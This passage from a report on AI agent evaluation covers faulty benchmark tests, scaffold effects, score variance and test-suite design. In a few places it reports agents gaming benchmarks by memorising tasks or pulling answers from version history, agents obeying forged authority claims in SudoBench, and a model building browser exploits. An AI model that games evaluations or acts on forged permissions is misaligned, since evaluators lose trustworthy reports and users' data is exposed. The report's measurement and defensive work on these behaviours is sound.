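New tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. The repairs came from the top 30 agents, and the new tests rejected at least one on half of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro (16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified), so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

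New tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where a repair had to match details of the reference fix to pass the new tests, and corrected those tests. Even with those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests rejected 1,683 repairs, or about 15% of the original total.

Some of the rejected repairs are also arguably correct. The Django request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords. A careful developer might handle them anyway, but a test for them comes close to checking a requirement that nobody gave the agent.

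### Tests that reject right repairs

Unstated requirements were one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The other was that models had memorised some of the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for support for type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed.
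- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not request. A SymPy task described one bug in a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These results matter for reliability because OpenAI had chosen tasks on which a capable agent often failed. An agent that chose the name `get_annotation` on some runs but not on others would get mixed results, even if its code worked every time. The vague OSWorld instructions that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote could cause similar variation.

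OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that memorization was raising scores while faulty tests lowered them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

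In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Automated agents with a human reviewer judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% to be. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which may explain some of the difference.

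By then, the best score on Pro had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could account for some of these passes. Some models also found the answers in a project's version history, which led the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to drop the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

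*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited a grader of short written answers and found that its main error was rejecting correct answers whose wording was not on its list of accepted answers. An agent that phrased the same correct answer differently on each run could therefore look inconsistent.

### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold

A score can also mislead someone who wants to compare models if it depends heavily on the scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models with four scaffolds in October 2026. On 45 long tasks from SWE-bench Verified, these two models changed places:

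| Model | With Codex CLI | With OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

If each scaffold helped both models equally, MiniMax M3 with OpenCode would score 53.8%, based on the averages in this table. It actually scored 9 points higher. This difference is an interaction, an effect of the specific combination of model and scaffold rather than of either alone. Mahmud and colleagues saw a similar effect when their ranking of models by robustness changed with the scaffold.

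Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study from the same month, measured how much each part contributes. They ran five models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in patient records. With three runs of every combination, this made 8,025 attempts. They split each average score into

$$\bar{y}_{mhs} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhs},$$

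where μ is the overall average, α the effect of model m, β the effect of scaffold h, γ their interaction and ε the deviation in run s. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%.

The 18% is calculated from averages over many tasks, so individual results could still have been unstable. The shares varied by type of work. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40%.

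These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds researchers compare. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that the scaffold mattered more than the model on 100 coding tasks, where changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, one change of scaffold added 11 points, while two changes of model made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points. If the models have similar abilities, the scaffold can easily decide which one ranks first.

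Scaffolds often affect whether an agent delivers an answer more than how good the answer is. Wang and colleagues found that answer rates differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points across ten combinations of model and task type. On questions that the agent answered with every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ZeroClaw scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at medical calculations.

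To find out why scaffolds matter, Wang and colleagues also built one with features they could switch off separately. In one version, the agent had to search for a tool and then call it through a second, general tool. After finding a tool, Qwen kept calling it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected such calls in 95 of 96 attempts at medical calculations. The agent used three times as many tokens, but its score did not change.

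Whether an attempt ends normally doesn't reliably indicate whether it succeeded. On a test of office work, Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2.7 ended every attempt normally with Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. With DeepAgents, it ended 53% of attempts normally and scored 59, because attempts that ended abnormally could still earn credit for completed work.

### What benchmark papers disclose

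Readers often can't check for these problems because papers omit the details they need. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and grader, the scaffold and its environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each kind as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1).

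The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older tests without agents. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. None identified the exact software environment, so someone following the same instructions a year later could get different software.

One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi list several borderline scores that another reader might change. Changing one would move the agent average by only about 0.01. The small sample is a bigger limitation. It also consists of the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later reports of results may disclose more. A low score doesn't mean that an experiment was faulty.

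### Cheap checks

An evaluator can separate grader variation from agent variation by grading one saved attempt several times. The agent's actions are fixed, so any change in the result comes from the grader. If the result stays the same each time but changes when the agent tries again, the cause is more likely to be the agent or its environment.

A grader can also be wrong in the same way every time. Two quick tests catch many such faults: the reference solution should pass, and an attempt that does nothing should fail. The second test would expose the τ-bench tasks that pass whenever the database is unchanged. Neither test would catch the pylint problem, where the reference fix passes but other valid fixes fail. To find faults like that, someone has to read a few failed attempts, starting with tasks that strong agents fail every time or solve only on some runs.

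Other checks need only numbers that the software already has. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that the grader checked. Readers who saw "30% correct, 51% graded" would have had reason not to trust the gap on HAL. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how often the agent gave an answer at all. If that rate changes sharply when the same model runs in another scaffold, the scaffold is probably interfering with the delivery of answers.

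Liu also suggests recording whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader performed each logged action, and giving the grader's version with every score. When maintainers regrade old attempts, they should list every result that changed, and the software should stop if too many recorded tool calls fail. That last rule would probably have caught the telecom error before it produced a score.

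Reading logs takes more work, but an agent can do much of it. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversation with users, uses one to check every run against a 13-point list that includes leaked tests and invented test results. Keeping the list up to date takes about one person-day per batch of runs. *UserSWE* records suspicious behaviour separately from whether it changed the result, so if an agent tries to look up the answer and the system blocks it, the run is flagged but its score can stand.

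## What one benchmark score can support

Even with a perfect grader, a benchmark score is partly luck. An agent that solves 300 of 500 tasks in one run, for a score of 60%, might have scored higher or lower on 500 other tasks of the same kind, or on a second run of the same tasks. Whether these differences matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

### The variance of a score

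If a benchmark's N tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, and an agent attempts each one K times, the agent's success rate on any one task can differ from its average over the pool for two reasons. The task may be unusually easy or hard for this agent, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky on its K runs.

Let τ² be the between-task variance and σ² the within-task variance of a single run. For a task with success rate p, the within-task variance is p(1 − p), and σ² is its average over all tasks. Averaging K independent runs divides σ² by K but leaves τ² unchanged, because every run faces the same task. The two kinds of luck are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to τ² + σ²/K for one task. Averaging over N independent tasks then divides the sum by N:

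$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}{N}.$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the agent's success rate over the whole pool.

Suppose the agent with 60% always solves 220 of the 500 tasks, never solves 120, and has an even chance on the other 160. Its between-task variance is 0.16 and its within-task variance is 0.08, which gives these standard errors:

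| Tasks | Runs per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

Running each of the 500 tasks ten times instead of once takes ten times as many attempts and barely improves the estimate of how the agent would do on the whole pool. Even unlimited runs would only show how it does on these 500 tasks, not whether they are easier or harder than the rest. Spreading the same 5,000 attempts over 5,000 tasks would give a much better estimate.

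With one run per task, the standard error depends only on the score and the number of tasks, because τ² and σ² add up to the success rate times the failure rate. A score of 60% on 500 tasks gives a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a 95% interval of about 56% to 64%. But one run per task is not enough to tell how the 0.24 divides between the two variances. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has only between-task variance, so repeating the benchmark adds no information. The variance is all within-task if the agent has a 60% chance on every task, and then ten runs are as useful as ten times as many tasks.

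### When only within-task variance matters

Between-task variance doesn't contribute to the standard error if the question is only about the tasks tested. A developer may want to know whether an update changed the agent's success rate on a fixed set of tests, or an airline may have a complete list of the 50 kinds of request its agent will handle. For the agent above, the standard error on its 500 tasks is 1.3 points with one run and 0.4 points with ten, so extra runs reduce it a lot.

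A score from a single task supports the narrowest conclusion. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, telling two agents apart would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the size of the difference. That many runs would show which agent does better on that task, but not which does better on a slightly different one. When the researchers tested the agents' programs on flights from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code.

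### How much totals move when researchers repeat them

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, then repeated this in a separate session. The agent solved 20.1% of its attempts in one session and 18.9% in the other. It solved 10 tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35.

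Nguyen estimated that run-to-run luck gave a session's total a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If all 512 attempts had been independent with the same chance of success, the standard deviation would have been 1.75 points. Within-task variance made up 34% of the total variance, close to the one third in the worked example.

Putting Nguyen's figures into the formula gives a standard error of about 3 points for the agent's success rate on new, similar tasks, because 128 tasks are a fairly small sample. The agreement between the two sessions therefore does not mean that this rate is known to within a point or so.

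*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act only on requests they have the authority to carry out. Its scenarios come in pairs. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client list to a colleague. The runtime (the software that hosts the agent) marks the memo's author as a verified colleague in the first version and as an unverified outsider in the second. A model passes the pair only if it sends the list in the first version and not in the second.

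Siu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with five models, 27,000 runs in total. They calculated a separate score from 45 pairs for each combination of model, type of attack and information given to the model. A single run's score differed from the five-run mean by an average of 3.0 points, slightly more than the 2.2 points that one pair contributes. They consider the choice of scenarios a larger source of uncertainty. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error for 45 pairs is about 7 points.

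*Accelerate Bench* provides similar evidence about rankings. Eight of its twelve agents ran three times on each task, and their totals varied less than their results on single tasks. Between any two of the three rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed places in the ranking (Kendall's τ of 0.79 to 0.86). In a later version of the benchmark, the standard deviation of the total over three runs was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Some of that variation came from the scoring, since rescoring the same finished programs moved the totals by about 1.5 points.

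### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out, because a hard task usually lowers both scores. An evaluator can use this by calculating the difference between the agents on each task and then averaging the differences. If δ² is the variance of the difference between their true success rates across tasks, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-task variances, then

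$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \frac{\delta^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{N}.$$

Suppose both agents have the variances in the worked example, and their success rates on the 500 tasks have a correlation of 0.9. Then δ² is 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.032, and the standard error of the difference is:

| | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent gets its own random tasks | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
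| Both agents get the same tasks | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance. But an evaluator needs both agents' results on every task to calculate the smaller standard error, and many leaderboards publish only totals. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes paired comparisons, error bars and sample-size calculations for language models, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used these methods to estimate how many runs they needed.

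Even paired comparisons need many tasks. The later version of *Accelerate Bench* has 32 tasks, and 16 agents attempted each task once. The score is the average share of running time that an agent's program saves. The researchers drew 32 of these tasks at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two agents' scores each time to see how much it depended on the choice of tasks.

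Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2%, but the 95% interval for Opus's lead ran from 0.1 to 18.2 points. Only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents had an interval that excluded zero. Opus's total also depended on the researchers' decision to count three runs as failures after its provider's safety system stopped them. On the other 29 tasks, it scored 65.6%.

### How many runs it takes to detect a gain

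Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times researchers would need to run two agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to detect a real difference between them. If s is the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run and Δ is the true difference, the number of runs for each agent is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. The researchers used the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their own experiment:

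| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. At the median standard deviation, detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent, or 36,000 attempts in total. The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula assumes that researchers know s, which they can't estimate from a single run.

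This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it covers only within-task variance. In the paired example above, the estimate for other tasks of the same kind would still have a standard error of 0.8 points even with unlimited runs. Researchers could therefore be almost certain that an agent had gained one point on these 500 tasks without knowing whether it would do better on 500 others.

### Tasks that share a codebase

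The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but coding benchmarks often take many tasks from each project. An agent that knows Django well may do better on all the Django tasks, so 40 of them provide less information than 40 tasks from different projects. If each project contributes m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same project, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

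$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

Suppose 500 tasks come evenly from 12 projects, about 42 from each, and the correlation between results within a project is only 0.05. The variance roughly triples, and the standard error of the score rises from 2.2 to 3.8 points. The 500 tasks then give about as much precision as 165 independent ones. An uneven split increases the variance further, and almost half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django. This adjustment matters to someone who wants to predict results on other projects, but much less to someone who cares only about these 12.

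Nguyen found that the agent's success rate ranged from 7% to 34% across projects with 10 to 24 tasks each. Nguyen therefore treated each project as one unit when testing whether a change had improved the agent, and simulated how often this test would detect a real gain. With 200 tasks from 20 projects, the test would detect a gain of about 5 points spread evenly across projects roughly 90% of the time, but would detect a gain confined to four projects only 25% of the time.

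### Choosing the best of several scores

A score is less trustworthy if someone picked it because it was high. Suppose a developer tests five equally good variants of an agent and reports the highest score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the reported score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Nguyen was preparing for a competition that allowed one official test a day and published each agent's score on 58 hidden tasks. In ten public submissions of one identical agent, the results ranged from 8 to 11 solved tasks. Nguyen therefore tested changes locally, in three rounds. Each round compared several variants with the original agent on 48 tasks, then tested the best variant once on new tasks:

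| What the variants changed | Variants | Best variant's lead | Its gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | 6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | 1.0 point | −0.39 points |
| An added sub-agent step | 2 | 5.2 points | 4.10 points |

None of the three passed the test that Nguyen had fixed in advance. The sub-agent step may be a real improvement, but a gain at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and Nguyen's limit was 2.5%.

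Choosing tasks after seeing the results is just as misleading. In Nguyen's simulations, a change with no effect passed the test less than 2% of the time. When the developer could first drop the tasks with the worst results, such a change passed 32% of the time on the smaller set of tasks and 41% on the larger one. Evaluators should therefore decide which faulty tasks to remove before seeing the agents' results on them.

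### Do rankings carry over to other work?

These errors may matter little in practice if models tend to rank similarly across many benchmarks, because even a noisy score on one benchmark would then be a useful sign of general ability. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks depends on such agreement.

This argument works better for models that differ widely in ability than for models of similar ability. Suppose a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of its general ability and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across all models, old and new, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation between two benchmarks would then be 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 2 points, which would reduce the correlation to 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. Both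 benchmarks would still easily separate a leading model from one released two years earlier, but they would often rank different leading models first.

Epoch's tests of real work provide a rough check on the index. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The October 2026 round included six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The two models were also only two points apart on the index in Lee's comparison, so the index and the real work agreed.

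In November, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points in Hong's work tests, although the two models nearly tied on the index. An employer who used the index to choose between them would have missed a potentially large difference.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about 0 to 34 points. This is too little evidence to refute the claim that rankings usually agree, but it does show that a tie on an index is a weak reason to treat two models as interchangeable.

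The index also does not show whether a model is good enough for a job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record on it with a score of 174, yet the model fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores and useful work can diverge. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not with people. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

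A single score would not measure reliability even if rankings by success rate agreed perfectly. When Mahmud and colleagues rewrote codebases, the ranking of models by success rate hardly changed, but the ranking by how much performance they lost differed between scaffolds.

### Rare failures

Average scores are a poor guide to failures that are rare but serious, such as an agent that sends private data to a stranger. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean test is

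$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After n runs without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Siu and colleagues used the exact version of this bound. They added a false claim to a document, either that a verified colleague had written the document or that the agent had a permission it lacked. Six of the ten models never acted on either claim in 15 runs with each. The researchers point out that a model with no failures in 15 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 18.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 acted on the false permission in 9 of 15 runs.

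Even 300 test runs without a failure may be too few for a widely used agent. With no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. One failure in the test raises the bound only to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations the agent will face. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The evaluator has tested only 30 independent cases, so the bound is 10%, not 1%. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who tries something new. Siu and colleagues used the simplest forgeries and expect more carefully worded ones to succeed more often.

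### One success and one failure in safety testing

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous. One confirmed success is enough to show that it can, provided that nobody leaked the answer and the success was not a lucky guess. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

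A single failure is much weaker evidence that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. The failure may also be due to the scaffold. MiniMax M3's success rate on long coding tasks rose from 31% to 63% when Zhang and colleagues switched scaffolds. An ability that works 5% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Over 100 independent attempts, such a model has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

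A single violation, such as emailing a client list to an unverified outsider, proves that an agent can behave unsafely. But an agent that refuses such a request once may still comply on the next run.

A single success or failure does not show how reliable an agent is. An evaluator who sees one working attack does not know whether the model would build another on the next attempt or only on the fiftieth.

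### Claims that a lone score supports

Suppose an agent scores 60% on 500 tasks in one run and the grader made no mistakes. The score and the list of solved tasks support some common claims but not others:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| The agent can solve each of the 300 tasks it passed | Yes, in the sense that it has done so once |
| Its success rate on similar tasks is between 56% and 64% | Yes, if the tasks are a random, independent sample |
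| It is better at such tasks than an agent that scored 45% | Yes, on the same condition, because the gap is almost five standard errors |
| It is better than an agent that scored 58% | No, because luck could easily explain the gap |
| It cannot solve the 200 tasks it failed | No, because it might solve some of them on another run |
| It will solve 60% of a particular company's tasks | No, unless those tasks resemble the benchmark's |
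| It can solve 60% of the tasks every time | No, because that would require repeated runs |
| It will still succeed if someone rewords a task or renames the code | No, because the benchmark used only one version of each task |

The agent in the worked example would solve about 45% of the tasks five times in a row. For agents with the same success rate, this figure can range from 8% to 60%.

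## Designing a test suite with variants and difficulty levels

An evaluator needs a test suite with repeated runs and task variants to find out whether an agent will succeed again, or still succeed after someone rewords the task or changes names in the code. This section uses the example of a software company that wants to know how reliably an agent repairs bugs in its Python projects. The same steps work for other jobs, with other factors in place of codebase size.

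### Deciding what the score is about

The evaluator starts by writing down which population of tasks the suite should represent, for example "bugs that users reported in our Python projects last year and that one developer fixed within two working days". This definition excludes new features and gives the evaluator a list to sample from at random. If the evaluator picked memorable bugs instead, the results would be a poor guide to how an agent handles ordinary ones.

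Results from a bug-repair suite are also weak evidence of how well an agent handles customer service. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* warn that reliability scores from a single benchmark can mislead, because an agent's results differ a lot between kinds of task.

The evaluator then chooses the factors to vary. Each one multiplies the work, so it should be something the company would act on. Here there are three:

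- Difficulty, measured by how long the repair took a skilled developer: under 15 minutes, one to two hours, or eight hours or more. The gaps are wide because estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of two or more.
- Codebase size: about 10,000, 100,000 or one million lines.
- The type of variant: a reworded request, rewritten code, or both.

### Crossing size with difficulty

If most of the long repairs came from large projects, an agent would appear to do worse in large codebases even if size made no difference. To prevent this, the evaluator includes the same number of task families for each of the nine combinations of difficulty and size. Some combinations will be rare in the company's records, so the evaluator should also note how common each one is to weight the results later.

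Crossing codebase size with difficulty does not remove every difference between tasks. An eight-hour repair in a million-line codebase may be mostly searching, while one in a small codebase may need an intricate fix. The evaluator can check for this by comparing how many files and lines the reference fixes change at each codebase size.

Each project has only one size, which limits what the suite can show about size. One sensible plan is to take seven projects of each size and one family per difficulty level from each project, which gives seven families in each of the nine cells. The suite then compares easy and hard repairs within the same 21 projects, but it compares small and large codebases using different projects, with seven of each size.

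### Writing families and checking every variant

Each family starts from a real bug, the seed, and has four versions: the original, one with a reworded request, one with rewritten code, and one with both changes. Each change appears in half of all runs, so every run helps to measure the effects of both rewording and rewriting.

The rewriting program should draw from a stated distribution of changes. Mahmud and colleagues outline several such programs that differ in one setting. One rewrites only the files the fix must change, and another rewrites everything except those files. Comparing agents' results under the two would show whether they have trouble with the faulty code or with the rest of the codebase.

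Before any agent sees a variant, the evaluator checks that it is solvable and still poses the same task:

1. The reference fix passes on the variant, and an attempt that changes nothing fails.
2. Apart from the tests for the bug, the project's tests give the same results as before.
3. Someone who has not seen the original request reads the reworded one and writes down what the repaired program should do. If this differs from the original requirement, the rewording lost or added something.
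4. The version history does not reveal the rewrites, since agents sometimes find and undo them.

For tasks other than coding, Gupta counts two requests as equivalent if the same final state satisfies both.

### Running a pilot and fixing the analysis

A pilot with one family per cell takes 108 runs and shows what the runs cost, how much results vary, and whether the tasks labeled "hard" are hard. It can also reveal that the categories need to change. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues first gathered 500 trial prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They found that their broad categories often mixed several skills in one prompt, so they replaced those categories with 23 narrower ones.

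The evaluator should use a different agent for the pilot than for the real test, so that nobody tunes the suite to the agent under study. After the pilot, the evaluator writes down the main comparison, how to calculate intervals, how to treat crashes and timeouts, and when to exclude a faulty task. Testing nine cells separately at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time, if the tests were independent. The plan should therefore name one or two main questions and label the rest as exploratory.

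### What 756 runs can show

The full design has nine cells, seven families per cell, four variants per family and three runs per variant, or 756 runs per agent. How precise it is depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose the agent's success rate is about 50% in every cell, and the total variance of 0.25 consists of 0.02 between projects, 0.10 between families in a project, 0.03 between variants in a family and 0.10 between runs. The variance of one cell's success rate is then

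$$\frac{0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03/4 + 0.10/12}{7} \approx 0.019,$$

which gives a standard error of about 14 points. Similar calculations give the other rows:

| Quantity | Standard error | Difference the suite would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Change after an update, on these same 252 variants | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| Effect of rewording, whole suite | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| Success rate across all nine cells | 5.3 points | |
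| Effect of rewording in one cell | 9.5 points | 27 points |
| Gap between two difficulty levels | 10.5 points | 29 points |
| Gap between two codebase sizes | 12.9 points | 36 points |
| Success rate in one cell | 13.9 points | |

The suite is good at detecting a faulty update and fairly good at measuring the average effect of a variant type, because both use paired comparisons. It would also detect a drop in success from 90% on easy repairs to 30% on hard ones.

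The test suite is too small to describe a single cell, because with only seven families the cell's 95% interval extends about 34 points either way. It would usually miss a 12-point loss in large codebases, as well as an effect as small as the 2.1-point average drop that Mahmud and colleagues measured after rewriting code. Detecting a 2.1-point drop would take about 1,100 families.

### How many runs per task

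An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between writing more tasks and running each one more often. Let c_t be the cost of writing and checking a task, c_r the cost of one run, N the number of tasks and K the number of runs per task. The budget is B = N(c_t + Kc_r). Putting N = B/(c_t + Kc_r) into the formula for the variance of a score gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K)(c_t + K c_r)}{B} = \frac{\tau^2 c_t + \sigma^2 c_r + K\tau^2 c_r + \sigma^2 c_t/K}{B},$$

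where τ² is the between-task variance and σ² the within-task variance. Only the last two terms of the sum depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their total is smallest when they are equal:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}.$$

For example, let a task cost $54 to write and check and a run cost $3, with a between-task variance of 0.16 and a within-task variance of 0.08. Then K = √(18 × 0.5) = 3. With $6,300 to spend, the options are:

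| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 4.7 points |
| 3 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 91 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 75 | 4.7 points |

Small departures from the optimum make little difference, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing, the formula gives a value below 1, so the evaluator should run as many different tasks as possible, once each.

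The same reasoning applies within families. If a family costs $600 to write, each variant costs $10 to prepare and check, and a run costs $3, the variances in the 756-run design give an optimum of 3.9 variants per family and 3.3 runs per variant, close to the design's four variants and three runs.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived this formula and measured the variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. The within-task variance was 0.28 times the between-task variance. At that ratio, five runs would be the best choice only if adding a problem used as much of the budget as 88 attempts, and even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The models gave single answers without tools at a low temperature of 0.3, so agents may vary more. For the small coding agent that Nguyen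 tested, the ratio was about 0.5.

They still recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate the two variances. Only some of the tasks need repeat runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran each of 880 coding tasks once and repeated a random 220. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-task variance. If 35 of the 220 pairs (16%) disagreed, the within-task variance would be about 0.08.

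The method uses the number of disagreements to calculate an interval for the average of all 4,400 planned runs, five per task. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average than one from 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The interval covers only the planned runs, so it does not predict results on new tasks.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage plan for allocating repeat runs. The evaluator first runs every task a few times, then gives more runs to the tasks whose results varied most. This improves the estimate for a fixed set of tasks, but a small pilot can mislead the evaluator about which tasks vary most. For example, a task with a 50% chance of success will give the same result in both of two pilot runs half of the time.

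When money is short, it is usually better to add new seed tasks than new wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of questions accounted for 80% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The paper recommended adding questions until they ran out and only then adding prompt variants. However, uncertainty intervals that ignored the effect of wording were too narrow at the smallest budgets.

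### Item response theory

A plain success rate treats all tasks alike. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. In the two-parameter version, the probability that an agent solves a task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

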